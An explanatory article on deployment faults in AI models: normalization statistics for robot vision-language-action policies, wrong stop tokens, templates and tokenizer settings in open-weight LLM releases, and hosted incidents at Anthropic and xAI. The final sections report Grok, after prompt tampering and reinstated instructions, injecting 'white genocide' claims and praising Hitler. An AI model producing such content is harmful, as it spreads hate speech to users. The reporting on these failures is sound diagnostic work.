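A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that also follows written instructions. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists three common ways to scale movements for training and convert them back when the model is used: by mean and standard deviation, by minimum and maximum, or by percentiles.

The first is the earlier formula, $a = \mu + \sigma\hat a$, which *MVP-LAM* (2026) applies to each part of a movement separately. If the mean is zero, an output of 1.0 moves the arm 2 cm when the stored standard deviation is 0.02 m, but 5 cm when the operator loads another robot's standard deviation of 0.05 m.

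Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, use percentiles instead. Apart from a tiny constant, their formula is

$$a = q_{01} + \frac{\hat a + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01}),$$

where 1% of the training movements are below $q_{01}$ and 99% are below $q_{99}$. If these are −0.04 and 0.06 m, an output of 0 moves the arm 1 cm. With percentiles of −0.05 and 0.05 m, the same output keeps it still.

According to *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training these models, scaling by percentiles suits data with outliers. If most movements are within 2 cm but one recording contains a 50 cm jerk, scaling by the maximum squeezes the ordinary movements into 4% of the range. The framework computes its statistics over each full dataset and writes them to stats.json. When two datasets are merged, the combined minimum and maximum are exact, but the percentiles are only approximate because the two summary files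 don't contain enough information to calculate them exactly.

*Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) explains that wrong statistics can change the direction of a movement as well as its size. Suppose a model outputs 1.0 for both forward and sideways movement. If both axes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the arm moves at 45 degrees from straight ahead. If the forward standard deviation is 0.05 m instead, the arm moves at about 22 degrees. An incorrect mean can also reverse a movement, which an incorrect standard deviation can't do because it is never negative.

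### Loading another dataset's statistics

In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) isolated this step in simulation. Tai used the correct percentiles to scale the movements in recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The simulator then replayed each recording from the same starting position, converting the movements back with either the correct percentiles or a related set. The related sets came from other task groups in the same project or from a mixture of them, so someone could plausibly pick one by mistake.

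| Task group | Successes with the correct statistics | Successes with related statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 2 to 8 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 0 to 4 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 or 1 |

The middle column shows only successes because Tai began with 30 recordings per group and kept the ones that replayed successfully. Partial errors in the percentiles also caused failures. With the most damaging substitute for the Goal tasks, moving the percentiles a quarter of the way toward the wrong values left 17 successes out of 28, and moving them halfway left seven. The gripper's commands were identical throughout, so the failures came from how the arm moved and turned.

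A replay doesn't use the camera, so it can't correct a reach that falls short. A live model might correct it at the next step, or the error might take the arm into positions that the model never trained on. Tai doesn't treat the counts as failure rates for real robots.

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of normalization statistics on physical robots. They trained π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, on four sequences of five tasks with one or two arms, such as stacking bowls and folding a T-shirt. Two of the conditions used the same training, with separate statistics for each task. When each task was tested with its own statistics, the average score was 62.0 out of 100. When every task was tested with the first task's statistics, the average was 25.9. That lower average includes the first task, for which the statistics were correct and which could contribute up to 20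 points. The statistics for joint readings and movements changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of misread positions from that of misdirected movements.

When the researchers recomputed the statistics at each round of training, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.7 points by the end, because the same output now stood for a different movement. They got the best results, an average score of 95.3, with a single set of percentiles that they never changed. They computed it from eight recordings of varied movements made before any task training.

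Normalization statistics don't have to come from the robot's own task to work well, as long as the model uses the same ones in training and deployment. *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task*, a Hugging Face model description, compares two versions trained to clear tables. One used statistics from its own recordings, and the other kept those of DROID, a large robot dataset in which the arm moved about five times as fast. The two made nearly identical predictions, and the DROID version did slightly better. But swapping their statistics files after training would make the first version move about five times too fast and the second about five times too slowly.

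Tai proposes a check that needs neither the model nor the robot. It converts sample movements once with the intended statistics and once with the statistics about to be used, then measures the difference between the results. In the Goal replays, 29% of attempts failed when the difference was under 0.05 in the simulator's units, and more than 90% failed when it was above 0.15. Those thresholds apply only to these simulated tasks, but any difference indicates that the statistics aren't the intended ones.

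### Missing and mismatched files in open robot models

Users of open models often have to choose the statistics themselves. Physical Intelligence's openpi software includes nine sets for its π0 models, one for each type of robot, and its guide, *Normalization statistics*, explains when to reuse them. Two of the sets are for Franka arms with seven joints and a gripper. The joint values in the DROID set are speeds, while the guide's general convention for π0 is to use joint angles. Both formats have eight numbers, so a program that checked only the length would accept either. The guide recommends training once with the existing statistics and once with new ones, then keeping whichever works better.

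OpenVLA, another open model, stores a table of statistics in its config.json, with an entry for each training dataset, and the caller selects an entry by name. In *Verify openvla in robosuite*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user applied the entry for the Bridge dataset in a different simulator. The arm should have moved down, but the vertical command was always upward. The user had also multiplied the movements by 100 to suit the simulator, and suspected that the two systems defined their coordinates differently. The thread doesn't establish the cause, and it is hard to tell wrong statistics from wrong axes by watching the arm.

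Sometimes the statistics are missing. In *dataset_stats is not provided on the model weights*, dflorea describes trying π0 through LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for robot learning. With scaling off, the simulated arm ran but gave "some funky results". With scaling on, the program stopped with an error because the mean was infinite. The error was more useful because it showed which numbers were missing. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, another user asks where to find the statistics for π0.5, and whether those of a fine-tuned version would work for testing. This kind of substitution made most of Tai's replays fail.

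LeRobot kept these statistics inside the weights file until September 2025, when a change by AdilZouitine (2025) moved them into separate processing steps that run before and after the network. Since then, a matching checksum for the weights file no longer shows that the statistics match. A program also has to call the final processing step itself, or the robot receives numbers that haven't been converted back into physical units. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* describes a script that extracts the statistics from an older model and removes them from its weights. The updated library can detect an old model that still needs this conversion and report an error.

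A redesign of LeRobot's calibration, the procedure that defines each joint's zero position, also changed what the physical units mean. For the SO100 and SO101 arms, zero used to mean an arm stretched out horizontally and now means the middle of each joint's range of motion. The scale changed from degrees to values from −100 to 100. Older recordings replay incorrectly if loaded directly, and a policy trained on them needs both its inputs and its outputs converted. For one shoulder joint, the conversion shifts the angle by 90 degrees and reverses its sign.

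Some libraries check for clearly wrong values. If a joint never moved in the training data, its stored standard deviation is almost zero, and dividing by it can turn a small movement into a number around 100 million. OpenTau, a library for robot policies, replaces such a deviation with 1 and logs a warning that the statistics are probably out of date or that an earlier step has set a value to zero. The check wouldn't catch a deviation of 0.05 m in place of 0.02 m, because both are plausible values.

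## Faults reported in open-weight releases

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, so outsiders can find mistakes in its files and report them publicly. These reports can prove that a fault occurs outside the laboratory and, at best, show how large its effect was in one setup. They can't show how often faults occur, because nobody reports working releases or unnoticed faults.

### Llama 3: answers that didn't stop

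When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, its chat models' files listed the wrong stop token. The models end a turn with the end-of-turn token (128009), but the files listed only the end-of-text token (128001).

Users saw the word "assistant" where an answer should have ended, followed by more text. *Endless generation*, by qenthousiast, describes a model that continued the conversation by itself, even with the official prompt format. The stray word probably came from the next turn's header, a role name between special tokens. Most software hides special tokens, so only the name was visible.

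The sample code in Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* passes both end tokens explicitly, so anyone who copied it avoided the problem.

Meta corrected its files one at a time. The security company Protect AI's list of the changes, *meta-llama / Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, shows two edits to generation_config.json, then one to tokenizer_config.json and one to config.json. Between these edits, a user of text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home, still got runaway answers. The user explains in Hugging Face's *tokenizer_config.json and config.json specify wrong EOS token* that the program read its stop token from tokenizer_config.json, which Meta had not yet corrected. An older bug report for the program contained the one-line fix. A fourth file, special_tokens_map.json, also contained the wrong token. Another Hugging Face user tried several edits and found none that worked in every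 program.

By then, other people had repackaged the models, and each copy needed its own correction. In *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json*, hypocoristique asked the owner of one copy to adopt a change that Meta had made five days earlier. In another request, hypocoristique pointed to a change Meta had made to config.json two days earlier. The requests have consecutive numbers, so they probably date from the same day, which would put Meta's two corrections about three days apart. In *update eos token*, Praful932 sent both changes to casperhansen, who merged them into another copy. For a copy of the larger 70B model, alugowski asked for the second stop token in *Update generation_config.json*, and Komposter43 reported endless chats in vLLM before the owner fixed them. Someone also published a Hugging Face repository containing only the corrected generation_config.json, for users to drop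 into a faulty copy.

GGUF users had to change the stop token number inside the model file. In the Hugging Face thread *stop token fix?*, a user shows how to do this with a small tool, which warns that the edit could make the file unusable. The packager noticed nothing strange at first but later re-uploaded the whole set. In April 2024, llama.cpp's developers changed the engine to look for end-of-turn tokens itself when the file doesn't list them, according to a record on the code-review site SemanticDiff. Updating the engine could therefore fix the problem for an old copy without anyone editing the file.

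One popular workaround was to set the software to stop generating text at the word "assistant", but a commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *this model can not stop* pointed out that no answer could then contain that word.

Nobody counted how many copies were never corrected. A copy downloaded in the first week still has the wrong number unless its owner has edited it, although newer software may compensate for the error.

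### Phi-4: a correction that removed too much

Microsoft's Phi-4 had a faulty tokenizer configuration. It used the end-of-text token to mark the start of a text and the end of an answer, and also as *padding* (filler that makes texts equally long during training). It should have used the end-of-turn marker for the end of an answer.

Willison (2025), in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, reports having seen end-of-turn markers at the end of Phi-4's answers. Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software and repackages models, explained why they appeared. They also found that the chat template opened an assistant turn even when the caller had switched that off. The padding token entry caused a problem for anyone who trained the model further. Training software ignores padding when it measures errors, so if the end token doubles as padding, the training doesn't teach the model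 to end its answers.

Microsoft took some time to accept the Hans' changes. In the Hugging Face discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a user asked whether the changes might cause incoherent answers or premature stopping. A Microsoft engineer replied that the team was testing for this. Fine-tuning had used the end-of-turn marker, but earlier training had also included the end-of-text token. Microsoft then merged the changes.

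Microsoft's *generation_config.json* correctly listed two stop tokens, 100257 for the end of a text and 100265 for the end of a turn, until a merged set of corrections removed 100257. In Hugging Face's *Intermittent nonsensical output*, a user asked for the capital of France and got the correct answer, followed by a new user turn with a mechanics exercise in Hindi. Restoring 100257 seemed to fix the problem. The Microsoft engineer gugarosa later proposed the same change, which, according to the description on Hugging Face, reverses only that part of the earlier corrections.

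Both diagnoses can be right. The tokenizer configuration needed the end-of-turn marker, and generation_config.json needed both tokens because the model sometimes produced the older one. Copies made between the two changes may have the corrected tokenizer but an incomplete list of stop tokens, so a newer copy isn't necessarily better.

### Kimi K2: three mismatches with vLLM

Llama 3's files were wrong for any program that relied on them. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a chat template that worked in Moonshot's own service but failed in vLLM. The model is known for calling tools, and Moonshot publishes a test to check whether other hosts get the same results. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the test's 4,000 requests on vLLM 0.11.0 with the September 2025 version of the model.

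| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before repair | vLLM after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests with a recorded result | 4,000 | 3,997 | 3,997 |
| attempted tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| invalid tool calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The first vLLM run produced 17% as many valid calls as the official service. In most of the failures, the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of attempting a call.

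To find the cause of the failures, the engineer ran Kimi's chat template separately and sent the finished text to vLLM's plain completion interface. Most failures disappeared, which meant the weights were fine and vLLM was using the template incorrectly. The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which a caller requests with the option `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Moonshot changed `tokenizer_config.json` to declare the option, and the engineer proposed that vLLM pass on standard options even when the function doesn't declare them.

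Some prompts still contained stray text after the marker was restored. When an earlier assistant message consisted only of a tool call, its text field was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, a format it uses internally for all messages. Kimi's template handled only plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms.

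The remaining mismatch was in tool-call identifiers. Kimi K2's identifiers should look like "functions.search:0", but if a conversation came from another system and contained "search:0", the model sometimes used the shorter form too. vLLM's parser then discarded the otherwise valid call because it couldn't find the dot. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all old identifiers before passing the conversation to the model. The engineer recommended that other hosts do the same and proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the prompts had already made the short identifiers rarer.

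vLLM's account gives two figures for the result. Its table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, while the text mentions 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones. These may come from two separate runs, since each pair adds up to a plausible total. Either figure is more than four times the original 218 and between 75% and 79% of the official service's 1,286.

The remaining errors had a different cause. The repaired model sometimes called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't offered in the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, so correcting the template further would not have helped. The account doesn't include the number of calls of this kind among the 316 or 318 invalid ones.

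vLLM also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, which is the share of requests that completed. The results of the faulty run add up to the same 3,997 requests. An operator who monitored only completed requests would have seen no difference between a service that lost five-sixths of its tool calls and one that had regained most of them.

Moonshot had been correcting these files since the model's release. According to the changelog reproduced by FriendliAI (2025), a hosting company, Moonshot fixed a template fault on July 15, 2025 that broke tool calls over several turns. It changed the template again on July 18, along with the default system prompt, and added support for named messages by August 11. Older copies keep the old template indefinitely, and vLLM advises users to check that their copy is newer than a specific correction, which differs between the July and September versions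 of the model.

### Kimi K3: no template at all

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 without a Jinja template. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM wrote its own version of that program. Engines that can run only Jinja templates, such as llama.cpp, had no template to run.

Unsloth uploaded a substitute template within hours. The developer of ChatLint, a set of tests for chat templates, reported in a request to Moonshot AI that the substitute's output differed from the official program's whenever a conversation declared tools. The request doesn't measure whether those differences made the model's answers worse.

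ChatLint's developer offered a more exact template, which matched the official program byte for byte in 24,000 randomly generated conversations and in 292 of 296 systematic tests. The template can't reproduce the official format when tool arguments arrive as JSON text, because Jinja templates can't parse JSON. OpenAI's interface returns arguments in that form, so servers have to parse them before applying the template.

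A second developer then tried the template in llama.cpp, and it failed whenever a tool's result followed a tool call. A variable named "items" clashed with a built-in function of llama.cpp's template engine. The template's author had tested 300 conversations with that engine without noticing the clash. Renaming the variable solved the problem, and the second developer put the corrected template into a GGUF copy. Other copies may still contain the earlier substitute template.

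The comparison also revealed a fault in Moonshot's own program, which drops any message with the role "developer" without reporting an error. OpenAI now prefers this role to "system" for an application's standing instructions in its interface. A company that moved its safety instructions into a developer message could lose them without noticing.

### A tokenizer that split quoted words

Mistral Small 3.1, released in March 2025, had a fault that was very hard to notice, unlike runaway answers or missing tool calls. Its tokenizer.json contained the wrong pattern for the pre-tokenizer, the step that cuts text into chunks. Mistral AI found that the file didn't match its own tokenization software and described the problem in a discussion on Hugging Face.

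The company's example is the word "The" in single quotation marks. The correct tokenizer produces three tokens: a quotation mark, "The" and another quotation mark. The published tokenizer also splits "The" into "T" and "he", producing four. Its faulty pattern matches the endings of English contractions, such as "'t" in "don't", regardless of capitalization, so it mistakes the opening quotation mark and the "T" for one of these endings. It also keeps a name like "userName" in one chunk, while the correct pattern splits it before the capital letter. Program code might therefore contain more mismatches than ordinary prose.

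Mistral AI found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens. Most chat models still worked well with far heavier splitting in the experiments described earlier, so the fault probably did little harm to ordinary chats. Mistral AI was more concerned about people who had trained the model further with the faulty tokenizer. They might get somewhat worse results and need longer training, although the company expected the effect to fade as training went on. Users asked whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models had been trained with the same pattern, but nobody in the discussion could confirm it.

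Hugging Face added an option to Transformers that corrects the pattern in Mistral's published file, along with a warning to switch it on. The warning also appeared for unrelated models. One user had seen it "a few thousand times" while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, which did not need the new pattern. The discussion lists the correction to Mistral's file as ready to merge but not yet merged, so people who downloaded the model after the announcement could still get the old pattern.

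### Deleted spaces in Llama 3

Llama 3 also had a less noticeable fault that lasted about two years. An entry in tokenizer_config.json made Transformers remove spaces before punctuation when turning tokens back into text. Yingshu noticed in 2024 that "help . and" came back as "help. and" (*About llama3 tokenizer*).

A proposal on Hugging Face from about March 2026 explains the history. The cleanup suited tokenizers from around 2019, which left unwanted spaces before commas and periods. Llama 3's tokenizer stores spaces inside its tokens, so it doesn't need the cleanup. Hugging Face's software for converting that tokenizer didn't set the entry, so the entry took the library's default of "true". Hugging Face changed the default to "false" in September 2024, but the published files already contained the old value.

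In the proposal's example, "x != y" becomes "x!= y", which means the same in Python. But a deleted space can break other code. The command "cp notes.txt ." copies a file into the current folder, but without the space before the period it has no destination and fails. A user would probably blame the model, although it had produced the correct tokens. According to the proposal, vLLM, SGLang and Meta's own tokenizer don't delete the spaces, so whether the same model's commands work could depend on which program runs it.

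Users had reported the fault by May 2024, and a Hugging Face developer agreed that the setting should be "false". Yet every version of Transformers that supported Llama 3, up to March 2026, produced the wrong text. The proposal's author asked for a one-line correction in 24 of Meta's repositories and 13 popular derivatives. These account for about 90% of downloads of the affected models the author had found, and about 170 less popular models remained.

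The Transformers developers then changed the library to ignore the setting for tokenizers like Llama 3's. This fixes all the uncorrected copies, but only for users who update. Those users will see different text from the same files, which can surprise them. The developers added an option for people who depend on the old behavior, with a name ending in "even_though_its_wrong_for_bpe". A companion change corrects the conversion software, so new conversions should have the right value.

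### Mistral Medium 3.5: an exact copy of a wrong file

Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3.5 on April 29, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*. One number in its Transformers configuration was wrong. Long answers began well and then became repetitive or contained broken code.

The number belongs to YaRN, a method of context-length scaling. Besides adjusting the rotation angles, YaRN multiplies the lists of numbers that an attention head compares by a factor

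$$f = \frac{0.1\,m \ln s + 1}{0.1\,m' \ln s + 1},$$

where $s$ is the ratio by which the context has grown, and $m$ and $m'$ are two settings. For this model $s$ is 64 and $m$ is 1. The published file also set $m'$, which it called mscale_all_dim, to 1, so the numerator and denominator canceled and $f$ was 1. With the correct value of 0, $f$ is 1.42. Because both lists in a comparison get this factor, the correct attention scores are $1.42^2$, or about twice, what the faulty file produced.

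Comparing copied settings with the original configuration cannot reveal an error in the original. In *mistral3*, danielhanchen (2026) ran the same input through three engines at a temperature of 0. vLLM finished its answer after 1,496 tokens, while llama.cpp and Transformers began to loop after about 1,000 and continued to the length limit. danielhanchen compared the tokens, templates and sampling settings and found no differences that mattered. The settings in the GGUF file also matched the Transformers configuration, so danielhanchen ruled them out and suspected rounding errors in llama.cpp's arithmetic. But the original configuration was wrong, and the GGUF file had copied the error.

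The correction came on May 1, apparently the same day as that analysis, so the original file was wrong for about two days. Unsloth's *Mistral 3.5* (2026) reports that Unsloth worked with Mistral AI on the problem and that changing the value from 1 to 0 solved it. On May 2, froggeric corrected a copy for Apple computers and told users that the weights had not changed (*Mistral Medium 3.5 128B MLX 4bit*, 2026). froggeric describes the loss of quality as starting beyond 4,096 tokens, but danielhanchen saw it much earlier.

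GGUF copies were harder to repair because they carry their own version of the setting. Mistral AI pinned a notice about them to the model's Hugging Face page, and its model description, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, warns that any GGUF file made from the earlier configuration has the fault. Hugging Face's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF* gives the same warning about older files still in circulation. Someone who only asks short questions may never find out whether their file has the fault.

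### Corrections by third parties

Outsiders found or helped fix several of these faults, and they often published a correction before the developer did. Some now maintain their own templates for official models. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, on Hugging Face, replaces the templates of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 with a single one and has reached version 22.3. Its author lists repairs for rendering errors and for prompts that prevented engines from reusing saved computation. The author also lists changes that shorten long contents and add a procedure for handling repeated errors by agents. A user who installs the template to fix a rendering error may therefore also change how an agent behaves.

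Whether a corrected template is safer than the original depends on what its author compared it with. Anyone can check the Kimi K3 template by running Moonshot's program and comparing the results. A template meant to improve on the official one has no such reference, so its author needs to test the model's answers. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the hosting company Fireworks AI, advises operators to compare a published template with the output of the developer's own service before using it. This works only while the developer offers a service, and it assumes that the service is correct.

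### Why conspicuous faults dominate the reports

Endless answers are much easier to notice than small losses of accuracy, which skews the reports. Suppose 100 releases produce endless answers and another 100 solve 2% fewer problems than they should, and users report half of the first group but only one in 50 of the second. The forums would contain 50 reports of endless answers and two of lower accuracy, although both faults are equally common.

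The Llama 3 case suggests that people miss even obvious faults. The GGUF packager who re-uploaded the files thought that many users avoided the problem through their application's settings and that most "don't even notice it". The same fault produced at least ten discussion threads, so counting threads would exaggerate the number of separate faults. More people also look at the files of popular models. About 170 derivatives of Llama 3 still had the space-deleting setting after volunteers had covered the most downloaded ones.

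People tend to find less obvious faults when they have a reference to compare against. Mistral AI had its own tokenizer, and the vLLM engineer had the tool-call counts from Moonshot's service. ChatLint's developer ran its tests on 786 templates and reports that only 14 passed without errors or warnings. That pass rate is much lower than the forums would suggest, but it depends on what the developer chose to warn about, and a warning doesn't necessarily mean that any answer changes.

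None of these reports measured refusals. People who run open models at home mostly complain about answers they can't use, and they have no reason to complain when a model becomes slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. Weakened refusals are therefore among the faults least likely to appear in public threads, however common they are.

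## Faults reported by companies that host models

A company that hosts its own model knows which server answered a request, what settings the server had and what its engineers changed that day. It can restore an earlier version and check whether the problem goes away. Customers can't see or do any of this, so the best evidence about what causes faults in live services comes from the companies, usually after weeks of complaints.

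### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the reports to a routing error, a wrong server configuration and a compiler fault, which overlapped in late August.

The routing error came first, on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for requests of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period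 had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

Anthropic reports that servers set up for long requests gave worse answers to short ones, but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is context-length scaling, which can change the computation even for short prompts.

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The configuration triggered an error in a speed optimization, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

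The compiler fault goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of 0. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32 bits for speed. In a simplified example, a probability of 0.701 rounds to 0.699 in the 16-bit format. If one step records 0.701 as the highest probability and the next step searches the rounded values for a token that reaches it, the search finds nothing. Anthropic added a workaround.

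In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the method with an exact one that is slightly slower. Anthropic notes that the exact method may include slightly different tokens near the top_p cutoff, so a few customers might benefit from adjusting their top_p setting.

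| Fault | Origin | Models | Dates | Largest published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| routing error | code | Sonnet 4 | from August 5, first fix September 4 | 16% in one hour |
| misconfigured TPU servers | configuration | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | none given |
| compiler fault | code | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | from August 25 or 26, last dated rollback September 12 | none given |

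In the routing error, faulty code sent requests to servers with unsuitable configurations. Nothing in the account suggests that a chat template, a tokenizer or any other file that ships with the weights was at fault. The account is therefore better evidence that a careful host can miss a serious fault for weeks than that any particular file is to blame.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

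Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and deployed to a small group first. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still be right.

The tests could also miss these faults because the resulting drop in score can be smaller than chance variation, or only slightly larger. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to a faulty server that answers them all wrong, the score falls by about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3. Even if 16% of the questions went to servers where accuracy was 70%, the score would fall by only 1.6 points. A test that doesn't pass through the production routing system can't detect a routing error, which is presumably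 why Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

User complaints were a better signal, but hard to use. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Anthropic says its privacy rules also kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

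Unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code, may be a better remedy for the compiler fault than better benchmarks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests". Such a test could compare the approximate method with an exact one on thousands of random inputs. It would need to cover the batch sizes and configurations that triggered the fault, but its result wouldn't depend on whether the model recovered from a bad token.

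### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In April 2026, after about six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributes the problems to three changes to the software around the model. Anthropic says customers who called the same models directly through its API were not affected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The default works much like a sampling default, because Claude Code sends it with each request unless the user picks another value. Anthropic announced the change within Claude Code and then made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default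 on April 7.

Anthropic made the March 26 change to save computation. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, since by then the server had discarded its saved computation and would have to process the conversation again anyway. A bug caused the program to keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and chose tools oddly. The repeated deletions also prevented the server from reusing saved computation, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

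Dropping earlier reasoning isn't always this harmful. In the agent experiments described above, gpt-oss-120b reached its official score even though the software around it discarded old reasoning. The Claude Code bug could also delete reasoning from the middle of the current task if the user sent a message while the model was using a tool.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

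A drop of this size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 70% to 67%, detecting it at two standard errors takes about 1,900 tasks with each prompt, by the formula used earlier, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Anthropic found the drop in one evaluation out of several, so chance may have exaggerated it, although chance is less likely to produce the same drop in two models. Anthropic also says that the instruction reduced performance in combination with other prompt changes, so it might be harmless in another prompt.

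### How separate changes looked like one decline

The dates in Anthropic's account show which changes were active when.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning deleted | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | yes | no | no |
| March 26 to April 6 | yes | yes | no |
| April 7 to 9 | no | yes | no |
| April 10 to 15 | no | no | no |
| April 16 to 19 | no | no | yes |

A developer who never changed the effort setting could have noticed weaker answers from the first week of March. One who always chose high effort but took long breaks would have noticed forgetfulness from March 26. One who always chose high effort and took no long breaks would have had no trouble until April 16. On a forum, all three would say that Claude Code had become worse, and the complaints would run from early March to late April with no common symptom or starting date. Even the mid-April gap between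 problems would be hard to see, because anyone who hadn't yet installed the April 10 update presumably still had the forgetfulness bug.

Anthropic's staff also had trouble seeing the pattern. Many used internal builds of the program, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. They took more than a week to find the cause.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, with less reasoning. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), these symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation. However, lower effort and deleted reasoning would explain them about equally well, so the analysis supports the complaints but does not distinguish between the two causes.

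### Grok in May 2025

Anthropic reports no change in refusals in either of its accounts. The clearest cases of a live service becoming less safe come from xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide. SpaceDaily reports that when another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the same subject.

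Late the next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its usual review, and it promised further checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people responsible.

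Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same edit caused this. The replies about South Africa repeated one unusual theme in unrelated conversations, which is what an inserted instruction would produce. The Holocaust replies did not show this pattern, so outsiders couldn't tell what caused them.

### Grok in July 2025

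On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and three days later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input had put outdated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and the update was live for 16 hours. xAI calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a passage copied on the website *groks instructies*.

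xAI removed parts of the instructions to see which of them mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

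Most reviewers would see nothing dangerous in these lines, two of which are ordinary advice about style. A check for obviously harmful instructions in prompts would probably have passed all of them.

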